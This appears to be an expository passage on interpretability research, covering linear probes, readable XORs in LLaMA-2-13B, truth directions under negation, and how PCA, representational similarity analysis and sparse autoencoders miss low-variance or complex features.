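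*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* comes closer to the original measurement, because it predicts activations from known properties of the image. It tested three sizes of DINOv3, a newer pretrained model, on drawings of people and animals. From the smallest model to the largest, the R² of probes for the objects' positions rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the share of activation variance explained by the positions fell from 26% to 17%. The paper treats the positions as one group, so it doesn't compare easy features with hard ones.

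The same paper shows that a large share of variance can come from the input rather than training. On images of a single flat shape, basic properties such as position and size explained 61% of the variance in an untrained network but only 9% in the pretrained one. Probes still decoded these properties better from the pretrained network.

Language models also complicate this kind of measurement, because a few directions can account for nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one direction held over 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, compared with about 4–5% in untrained copies. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of 768 directions held 90% of the variance after an early block of GPT-2, but keeping only the eight strongest directions ruined the model's predictions.

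A feature's share of the variance in such a layer depends heavily on any chance correlation with the dominant direction. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, that direction holds 92.7% of the variance. A feature whose correlation with it is only 0.3 would explain 0.3² × 92.7%, or about 8%, through that direction alone. This is more than the 7.3% in all the other directions combined. Anyone comparing easy and hard features in a language model would therefore first have to account for the dominant direction.

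## Do language models represent XORs that they do not need?

The networks in the previous sections learned parity because they were trained to output it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, examined the claim that when linear probes can read two features, a and b, from a large language model's activations, another probe can often read a XOR b too, even if the model has no evident use for it. Rohin Shah had made a narrower version of this claim in an online discussion. Marks ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported it.

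### Four clusters and a missing direction

Suppose a layer adds a vector u to its activations when a is true and a vector v when b is true. If we ignore everything else, the activations form four clusters centred on 0, u, v and u + v, the corners of a parallelogram. A probe can read a and b separately. It can also read AND or OR by adding the two signals and setting a high threshold for AND or a lower one for OR.

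A linear probe cannot recover XOR here, because the centres for "neither" and "both" have the same sum as the centres for "only a" and "only b". No straight line separates XOR's truth table for the same reason. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) checked this by embedding two random bits in 64 dimensions. A linear probe got their XOR right 50.1% of the time, while a probe that could also multiply activations got it right every time.

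For a linear probe to succeed, the clusters must depart from the parallelogram. If μ stands for a cluster's centre, the departure is

d = μ(both) − μ(only a) − μ(only b) + μ(neither)

If d points out of the plane of the parallelogram, the four centres form a tetrahedron, and a weighted sum can separate them in any way, including by XOR. A small d within the plane isn't enough to separate them by XOR.

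The model has to produce this extra direction for each pair of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and they have more than a million XORs if we include those of three or more features. It would be odd for a model to use capacity on so many combinations it doesn't need.

### What the probes found

Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated versions. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained logistic regression probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

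The probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every XOR that Marks tried. One was "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not", which Marks chose because it has no natural meaning. The result also held when the name came at the end. In another version, Marks followed random text with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a probe could recover the XOR of the last two words.

A probe can reach 75% accuracy by computing OR, so it must do better than that to show that the XOR is represented. Marks also subtracted the average representation of the negated statements from the representation of each negated statement, and did the same for the plain ones. After this, a linear probe could not detect "contains not", but it could still read the XOR of that feature with "Alice". The difference between Alice's and Bob's representations must therefore have changed when the statement contained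 a negation.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer beat the 75% baseline.

The dataset was small, with 2,400 training statements for 5,120 activations. Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which led commenters to question the data split. Marks attributed this to each word occurring equally often in true and false statements, so if the training set happens to contain more true statements about India, the test set contains more false ones. As a check, Marks then reran the probes on 10,000 inputs of the "banana" and "shed" kind.

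Attempts to reproduce the result had mixed success. One commenter on the post used a different model and combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the two features had over 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. The commenter called this result preliminary. Another commenter found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training. So "arbitrary XORs" is probably too strong a description, at least for small models.

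### How one unit creates an XOR signal

A model doesn't need to compute XOR on purpose for a probe to find it. With a and b as 0 or 1,

a XOR b = (a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

This is the counting formula from earlier, but a transformer needs only one new unit for it because its residual connections keep a and b available to the probe. That unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), computes AND, which the model may need for other reasons. The probe then gets XOR by subtracting twice the unit's output from a + b.

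The unit doesn't have to compute AND exactly. Here are three units with different constants:

| Input | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b − 0.5) | ReLU(a + b + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only a, or only b | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Departure d | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third unit is active on every input, so it only adds a and b. A ReLU unit with nonzero weights on a and b produces some XOR signal whenever its weighted sum is positive for some of the four combinations and negative for others. A trained model has many such units.

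The XOR signal is usually weak. In a layer that carries a, b and the AND unit, XOR explains only 1/11 of the variance, as in the counting code. Marks similarly found "contains not" in LLaMA's first principal component and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR was only visible from the sixth onwards.

### Computing many ANDs in superposition

Giving each pair its own AND unit would take 499,500 units for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer are enough if only a few features are active at once. In its construction, each unit receives a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are on. To read a AND b, a probe averages the units that receive both. Other features sometimes activate these units when a and b are not both on, but rarely many units at once, so the average is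 close to the right answer.

For a fixed error, the number of units needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the features reach the layer in superposition, the number of units needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

They also prove that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable without any training. To read a AND b, a probe adds the activations of units whose weights on a and b have the same sign and subtracts the activations of units whose weights have opposite signs. When the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active, turning on only a or only b gives an average activation of 0.40 in both groups, so they cancel. When both are on, the average is 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the other, so a difference remains.

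Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's XORs. The shuffled LLaMA's random layers didn't make the XOR readable, which is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Fabien Roger, a commenter on the post, passed random vectors through ten untrained layers and found that XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

These results suggest that random weights alone don't account for the nearly perfect accuracy in the trained model. They don't contradict the theorem, which covers very wide layers with few active features. Real text probably has many active features, and 2,400 examples may be too few to find a weak direction in 5,120 dimensions.

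### Purpose, interference or many weak clues

The model may still compute the XORs because they are useful. Shah pointed out that once a layer has directions for a, b and their XOR, later layers can read any Boolean function of a and b. This would help with negation, because "not" reverses whether a statement is true. The use of "true" XOR "banana" is less obvious. The commenter Gwern suggested that early layers might compute many combinations before later layers select the useful ones. If so, training a model to be sparse should remove most of the XORs.

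Another commenter, Hoagy, proposed that interference makes XORs readable. A model that computes many things at once may represent a slightly differently when b is present. If a adds the vector u when b is false and u + d when b is true, the shift d is the departure from the parallelogram. A consistent shift is therefore closely related to a readable XOR.

Attention could produce such a shift, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1 and tokens compete for them. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a resting token and any tokens that carry a or b. The total attention on a and b is then 0 if neither is present, 1/2 if one is, and 2/3 if both are. If another part of the model carries a + b without competition, then

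6 × (total attention) − 2 × (a + b)

equals 0, 1 and 0 in the three cases, which is XOR. Hoagy suggested looking for XORs in a small network with many features to learn and no reason to combine them. If interference is the cause, the XORs should become easier to read as the number of features grows.

Marks gave the most weight to a different explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with some Boolean function of a and b, and a probe can combine these features. Shuffling the weights would destroy the useful features, so this explanation fits the control. However, Marks thought it would be a bit surprising for such weak correlations to give nearly perfect accuracy on features as unrelated as a speaker's name and a negation.

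Probe accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a probe could read the XOR under any of them. I think the evidence favours some mixture of interference and useful computation, but no experiment in the discussion isolates either.

Later work finds nonlinear interactions between features in language models, though it doesn't test XORs of unrelated features. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a sparse autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B and predicted the autoencoder's errors from its features. Weighted sums and pairwise products of the features together removed about 23% of the error, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of that reduction. Changing one interaction feature affected formal and emotional words non-additively. The evidence for this effect is weak because Claflin selected that feature from 7,500 and the p-value was 0.027.

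In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed sets of autoencoder features and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Including pairwise interactions in the predictions improved their ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. *PolySAE* (2026) builds products of two and three features into the autoencoder. This improved probes' classification scores (F1) by about 8% on average across four language models.

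### When a probe learns the wrong feature

Suppose we train a probe for the feature a on data in which b is always false. On those data, a and a XOR b have the same value, so the probe can't distinguish them. If b is true in later data, they have opposite values.

The size of the problem depends on how strong the XOR signal is. In ±1 form, let A, B and their product AB have perpendicular directions, with strengths α, β and ξ. If B is always +1 in training, then AB = A, and the two classes differ along both A's direction and AB's. A probe that uses this difference gives each input the score

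α²A + ξ²AB

This is (α² + ξ²)A in training and (α² − ξ²)A once B becomes −1. If r = ξ²/α² is the variance due to XOR relative to the variance due to a, the gap between the classes shrinks to (1 − r)/(1 + r) of its training value. The table assumes equal noise in every direction and 98% accuracy on the training distribution.

| Variance due to XOR, relative to a | Remaining gap | Accuracy after b changes |
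|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 75% |
| 1/5 | 2/3 | 91% |
| 1/10 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 98% |

If XORs were as strong as the features they combine, the probe would fail completely whenever any feature that had been constant in training changed. Marks noted that real probes often do better, and found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. This makes sense if XORs are much weaker than the features they combine, as parity is in the small MLP. But even weak XORs can add up to a large effect. If ten features were constant in training, each with an XOR at a tenth of a's variance, changing all ten would eliminate the gap.

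Varying b independently of a in the training data removes the problem, because the XOR then no longer predicts a, but this is difficult to do for every feature a model represents. Penalising the probe's weights also helps. *Compressed Computation* calculated the readouts for its small network, where the largest weight was 40/3 for XOR and 4 for a single input. Regularisation will usually favour the smaller weights, although the paper notes that some penalties can reverse this.

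### Negation as a test case

A practical example of the problem is that truth probes often perform poorly on negated statements. Let "match" mean that a statement names the right country for a city, whether or not it contains "not". A statement is true if exactly one of "match" and "contains not" holds, so truth is the XOR of the two, and "match" is likewise the XOR of truth and negation. Truth and "match" always agree in statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those could learn either.

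*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the two using all four kinds of statement. It computes the difference between the averages for true and false statements, once for plain statements and once for negated ones. Adding the two differences gives a general truth direction, and subtracting one from the other gives a "polarity" direction, which is d up to sign and corresponds to "match".

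The stronger direction can vary by layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. By the formula above, a probe trained there on plain statements would tend to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. The model seems to represent the simpler feature before it combines that feature with negation.

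Training also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on simple statements, applied them to negated ones, and measured the separation between true and false statements in standard deviations. A negative separation means the probe ranked false statements above true ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 |

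This supports the argument in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

### Readable is not the same as used

Marks used "linearly represents" to mean only that a probe can read the feature, and didn't test whether LLaMA used any of the XORs. A feature that a probe can read may be of little use to the next layer. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can be linearly separable by such a small margin that the next layer can't make their AND linearly separable. Their definition of a linear representation therefore requires a readout close to 0 or 1 on every input.

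Testing whether a model uses an XOR requires an intervention. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes between directions that separate two classes and directions along which we can move a representation to make the model treat the feature as reversed. An incidental XOR could have the first kind of direction without the second. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes experiments that removed grammatical information from a model's activations. Removing it didn't always have a major effect on the model's performance, even when probes could read it accurately.

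When a task does require an XOR, an intervention can be more specific. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies logical inference with negation, where the answer depends on the product of two polarities. It transfers one polarity from another input and checks whether the answer matches the new product. In a second test, changing the polarity of an irrelevant assumption should leave the answer the same. A readable XOR alone would be no reason to expect a model to pass both tests.

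A model can also represent an XOR that it needs but barely use it. In *Represented but misread*, probes trained on negated statements could tell true from false perfectly in OLMo 2 and Apertus before fine-tuning. Yet OLMo 2's answers separated true statements from false ones by only 0.80 standard deviations, and Apertus's separated them by 0.88 in the wrong direction. The answers may have followed "match" instead of truth, but the study didn't check this for individual statements.

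## What do common interpretability methods miss as a result?

Many methods for studying a network's activity mainly capture whatever varies most, which in the MLP is the easy bit A. A researcher who didn't know the task could describe how the network represents A without noticing that it also computes a parity. Lampinen and colleagues tested several common methods on networks whose features they already knew, so they could check what each method missed.

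### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the principal components of a layer's activations by how much variance each explains. Researchers often plot the first two, or keep only the first few to get a simpler model.

The four-unit counting code shows how keeping only the first component can remove parity. That component holds about 94% of the variance and rises steadily with the number of ones. With the other components removed, the network's readout is almost exactly 0.5 on every input, halfway between odd and even. Even a new threshold fitted to that component would classify at most 11 of the 16 patterns correctly.

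In the trained MLP, a plot of the first two components has clear clusters for the two values of A, with odd and even inputs mixed in each. Odd and even inputs separate only along the third component. Lampinen and colleagues then trained networks on the same parity alongside more easy bits.

| Easy bits learned | Component that separates odd from even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd |
| 2 | 4th |
| 3 | 5th |
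| 4 | 6th |

Each extra easy bit pushes parity one place down the ranking of components. The researchers were surprised that a single easy bit takes up two components, since one would be enough. They expect that in a network with hundreds of features, the easy ones would obscure some of the complex ones in any typical plot.

They also kept only the first few components of one MLP and checked its answers. With two components, the network still got A right every time, but its parity answers stayed at chance until it had at least four. The plots suggest three, so the exact number probably varies between networks. When they discarded the top components instead, the answers about A failed first.

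Another popular method, t-SNE, draws a two-dimensional map that tries to keep each input close to its nearest neighbours. Large distances between clusters affect it less than they affect PCA, and it separated odd from even inputs quite clearly when there was one easy bit. With four easy bits, there are 32 combinations of easy bits and parity instead of four, and the parity would have been hard to spot if the researchers hadn't already labelled the points.

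A simplified model can also seem more faithful to the original than it is when it is tested only on familiar kinds of data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks that included balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the transformers' representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of data than on tests of systematic generalisation.

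Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder tests may depend on complex features with little variance, which the simplification removes. For example, a network might use an easy feature on most inputs and a hard one only on rare inputs, so removing the hard feature would barely reduce its performance on ordinary data. Their demonstration used an MLP, so this remains a hypothesis about the transformers. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Friedman and colleagues found some cases where the simplified version generalised better than the original.

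### Comparing networks by similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks without matching their units. It measures the distance between one network's representations of each pair of inputs, does the same for the other network, and correlates the two lists of distances. Neuroscientists use it to compare models with brains.

Large signals have even more influence here than in PCA. Suppose a layer represents A and the parity in perpendicular directions, with variances a² and b². The squared distance between two inputs is 4a² if they differ in A, plus 4b² if they differ in parity. Across all pairs, these squared distances correlate at a²/√(a⁴ + b⁴) with those in a network that represents only A, and at b²/√(a⁴ + b⁴) with those in a network that represents only the parity.

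| Variance due to A, relative to parity | Correlation with an A-only network | Correlation with a parity-only network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

With a tenfold gap, a network that gets both features right looks almost identical to one that has never learned parity.

Hermann and Lampinen found this pattern four years before the main study, in *What shapes feature representations?* Their inputs had 32 bits, with an easy single-bit feature in one half and an XOR in the other. Some MLPs were trained to output both features, and others to predict a single label that matched the XOR 90% of the time. The easy feature always matched this label for some of the single-label MLPs and didn't help predict it for others.

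The networks trained on both features closely resembled those that could rely on the easy one. Separate runs with a useful easy feature also produced much more similar representations than runs that had to rely on the XOR. Part of this difference may come from the labels, which were noisy only for the networks that depended on the XOR. But the difference also fits the many-codes explanation, since different runs can learn different ways to compute XOR. *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”* gives a correlation of −0.8 between the two idealised XOR codes when RSA uses straight-line distances. It also reports much the same results for the trained networks with two other measures of similarity.

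The same paper compared image networks trained to recognise shape or texture. The average similarity between two networks trained on shape was 0.62, the same as between two untrained networks. For texture, which was harder, the average was only 0.41, so by this measure, networks trained on texture were less alike than untrained ones.

Lampinen and colleagues later trained five MLPs on each of many pairs of features. The representations of two networks that computed parities of different bits could look less similar to each other than either did to those of a network that computed only linear features. Cosine distance, which ignores the length of each representation, gave a similar pattern. In their 2025 paper, even networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same input bits. This is probably because networks trained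 on hard tasks use different intermediate steps from one another but still weakly represent the individual bits, which networks trained on easy tasks represent strongly.

This matters in neuroscience because researchers often treat the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the highest score a model of the brain could get. In the MLP experiment, the easy networks would reach that score for the hard networks even though they can't do the hard tasks.

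Distances between representations in two networks can have a correlation of 0.995 even if one network lacks the parity altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that two networks with similar representations must also be similar on every task derived from the input, but its definition of similarity is much stricter than a high RSA score. It compares the representations on the task of reconstructing the whole input. Braun and colleagues also show that linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations.

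### Building on a representation

Engineers often train a new classifier on a trained network's activity. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their MLPs, using a new label that A and the parity each matched equally often, independently of each other. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one of the two features predicted the label.

When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became stronger predictors, the classifiers relied more on A. Linear and nonlinear classifiers behaved similarly.

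Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this preference. Suppose each feature matches the label 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right on 81% of examples, and exactly one is right on 18%. A classifier that uses both equally has to guess when they disagree, so it is right on 81% + 9% = 90% of examples, no better than if it used either feature alone. The second feature only helps identify which predictions are reliable.

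The training loss is lower when the model is more confident in correct answers, so the best solution uses both features. But gradient training strengthens the weights on large signals first, and the more reliable A is, the less error remains to strengthen the weights on parity. This would explain why the preference for A grows with its reliability, although nobody has tested this explanation.

The networks in *What shapes feature representations?* started from raw bits and showed a similar preference. They relied on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the XOR matched it 90% of the time. The XOR was also harder to compute from the raw bits, whereas the newer classifiers could read both features with a weighted sum. Their preference therefore probably comes from signal strength. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the later layers of a single network may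 favour strong features in the same way, which would amplify the original preference for simple functions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to a meaningful feature. The training loss includes the squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a feature adds its variance to that error, so leaving A out of the reconstruction of the MLP's penultimate layer would add ten times as much error as leaving out the parity.

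Many SAEs also pay a penalty for each active entry. If a signal has strength a and its entry has activation z, the loss for that signal is

(a − z)² + λz

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best z is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. If A's signal has a strength of 3, parity's has a strength of 1 and λ is 2, the SAE rebuilds A with an activation of 2 and drops the parity completely. These strengths roughly match the MLP's tenfold gap in variance.

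Lampinen and colleagues argue that SAEs may miss important features for this reason, but they didn't train one to check. The danger may be small in their own MLP, because an SAE that explained 99% of the variance there couldn't have missed a feature that accounts for 5% of it. The argument matters most for features that account for less variance than the SAE leaves unexplained.

That error can be much larger than it appears. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, trained SAEs on ten language models in which one direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs rebuilt this direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

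unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share ÷ (1 − w)

For example, if the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE explains 99.8% of the total, the SAE misses a fifth of the variance outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The dominant direction also made it harder to identify important entries. In the worst-affected models, on average about 47 of the 50 entries with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This made the top entries much more consistent. It also cut the hidden error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

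These results confirm that a squared-error score can hide large omissions. They don't show that the omissions are complex features, because the experiments didn't compare easy and hard features. The problem also depends on the model and on how researchers prepare its activations. Some publicly released SAEs that normalise activations first have almost the same error inside and outside the dominant direction.

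Variance also affects which entries an SAE uses. Some SAEs keep only the k most active entries for each input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in one such SAE, trained on the DNA model Evo1, 71% of entries were never among the k most active, even after the researchers had subtracted the average activation. The median variance of the signals feeding the other 29% was 2.9 times that of the signals feeding the unused entries. Some low-variance entries were still used, because they peaked on inputs where the entries usually kept were only moderately active.

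An SAE can lose a complex signal even if the signal's total variance is large. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an idealised SAE with the loss above. They compare a simple cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along one direction, with a complex signal spread randomly over many. Suppose both have a total strength of 1, the complex signal covers 100 directions, and λ is 0.6. The cue keeps 49% of its squared strength. By their theorem, the complex signal keeps at most 0.3%, because its strength in each direction is typically about 0.1 and the penalty removes anything below 0.3. An SAE could lose the intermediate steps of parity in the same way if they are spread over many directions.

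Their January 2026 experiments searched six language models for entries that represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 entries that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then took the words that most activated each entry and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the entries, including some that rose only slightly. For 248 of the remaining entries, another language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the entry and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. None of the 248 met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

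The results are a good reason to doubt labels based only on a difference in activation, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs miss hard features. Parity has a right answer for every input, whereas Ma and colleagues had to define what counts as reasoning and chose a strict definition. They also point out that reasoning could be spread over many entries, which tests of single entries would miss.

### Many explanations for one XOR

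Even when researchers find the right activity, they may not be able to tell how the network uses it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, and found 59 circuits in it, meaning subsets of the units and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. It then listed every way to label each circuit's units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, which gave 114,230 interpretations in total. Another network trained on XOR had 85 circuits and 45,543 interpretations.

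These numbers are large partly because a unit often has more than two levels of activity. If a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many inputs are on, a threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. Each choice then allows several labels for the units in the next layer. One circuit with four hidden units had 24 interpretations.

The paper counts these as incompatible explanations because they name different algorithms. But many of them describe the same activity with the thresholds in different places, so the 114,230 interpretations don't all describe different mechanisms. The 59 circuits are harder to dismiss because they involve different parts of the network. The problem also seems to persist in larger networks. In an MLP trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

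The paper leaves open whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that correctly predicts what the network will do, and how it will respond to changes, may be good enough even if it isn't the only one. In the paper's experiments, choosing the simplest circuit didn't settle which explanation was the true one.

### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues take their most extreme example, homomorphic encryption, from cryptography. A scheme published by van Dijk and others in 2010 shows how a computer can calculate with data that stays encrypted. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, we choose random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and calculate

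c = m + 2r + pq

We decrypt c by taking the remainder after dividing by p and checking whether it is odd. Suppose p is 101. One encryption of the bit 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,217. Their sum is 1,931, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Their product leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the AND of the two bits. A computer can therefore calculate XORs and ANDs without the key, and any Boolean function is a combination of these. Real schemes use far larger numbers and take extra steps to stop the random part from growing too large.

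If q is a random number from 0 to 99, a regression of c on the bit would explain only about 3 parts in 100 million of the variance in c, even though the bit fully determines the result of the calculation.

The example proves that a system can compute with a feature that no simple analysis of its activity would detect, but it doesn't show that trained networks do this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits may push brains and neural networks towards simpler codes. A network whose output is unencrypted must also decrypt the answer somewhere. In the MLP, the parity must be readable by a weighted sum in the penultimate layer, where one could find and change it using the earlier intervention test.

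### How far the problems can be corrected

Lampinen and colleagues don't think these problems make studying representations hopeless. The features with the most variance often do matter. The MLP does use A, and a network trained on both features resembles an A-only network partly because the two share a computation. An analysis that finds A is therefore correct, though it may be incomplete.

It is hard to know how far that is, because a plot with two neat clusters doesn't show that a second feature is missing. Researchers may keep studying the features that are easiest to detect, which Lampinen and colleagues compare to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. High variance doesn't guarantee importance either, since at most two of the 64 dimensions in the MLP's penultimate layer can affect its answers.

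Rescaling all the principal components to the same variance would make the parity easier to find, but it would also amplify 62 irrelevant dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar trade-off in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where this kind of rescaling reduced the SAE's error outside the dominant direction by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large.

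Interventions give stronger evidence because they test whether changing a feature changes the network's answers. But researchers first have to choose what to change, usually with PCA, regression or clustering. An intervention can therefore confirm that A matters without revealing that the parity exists.

A more useful intervention would remove everything except the features researchers have already found, then test all of the network's behaviour. If we kept only A's direction in the MLP, accuracy on parity would drop to chance, showing that we had missed a feature. Lampinen and colleagues recommend this focus on complete behaviour. Testing all behaviour is simple for a network with two labelled outputs, but nobody can list everything a language model does, and the inputs that depend on a hard feature may be rare.

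A researcher who knows the task can make a more direct correction. The regression with an indicator for every pattern of W, X, Y and Z captures all the activity that depends only on those bits. With 32 input bits, the length given in the main text of the 2024 paper, there are 35,960 sets of four, so a researcher could try them all without knowing which four mattered. A parity of eight bits would require about 10.5 million sets, each with 256 patterns. For a language model, researchers don't have a complete list of input properties from which to form the sets. Lampinen and colleagues accept that their corrections would be difficult or impossible to apply to a language model or a brain.
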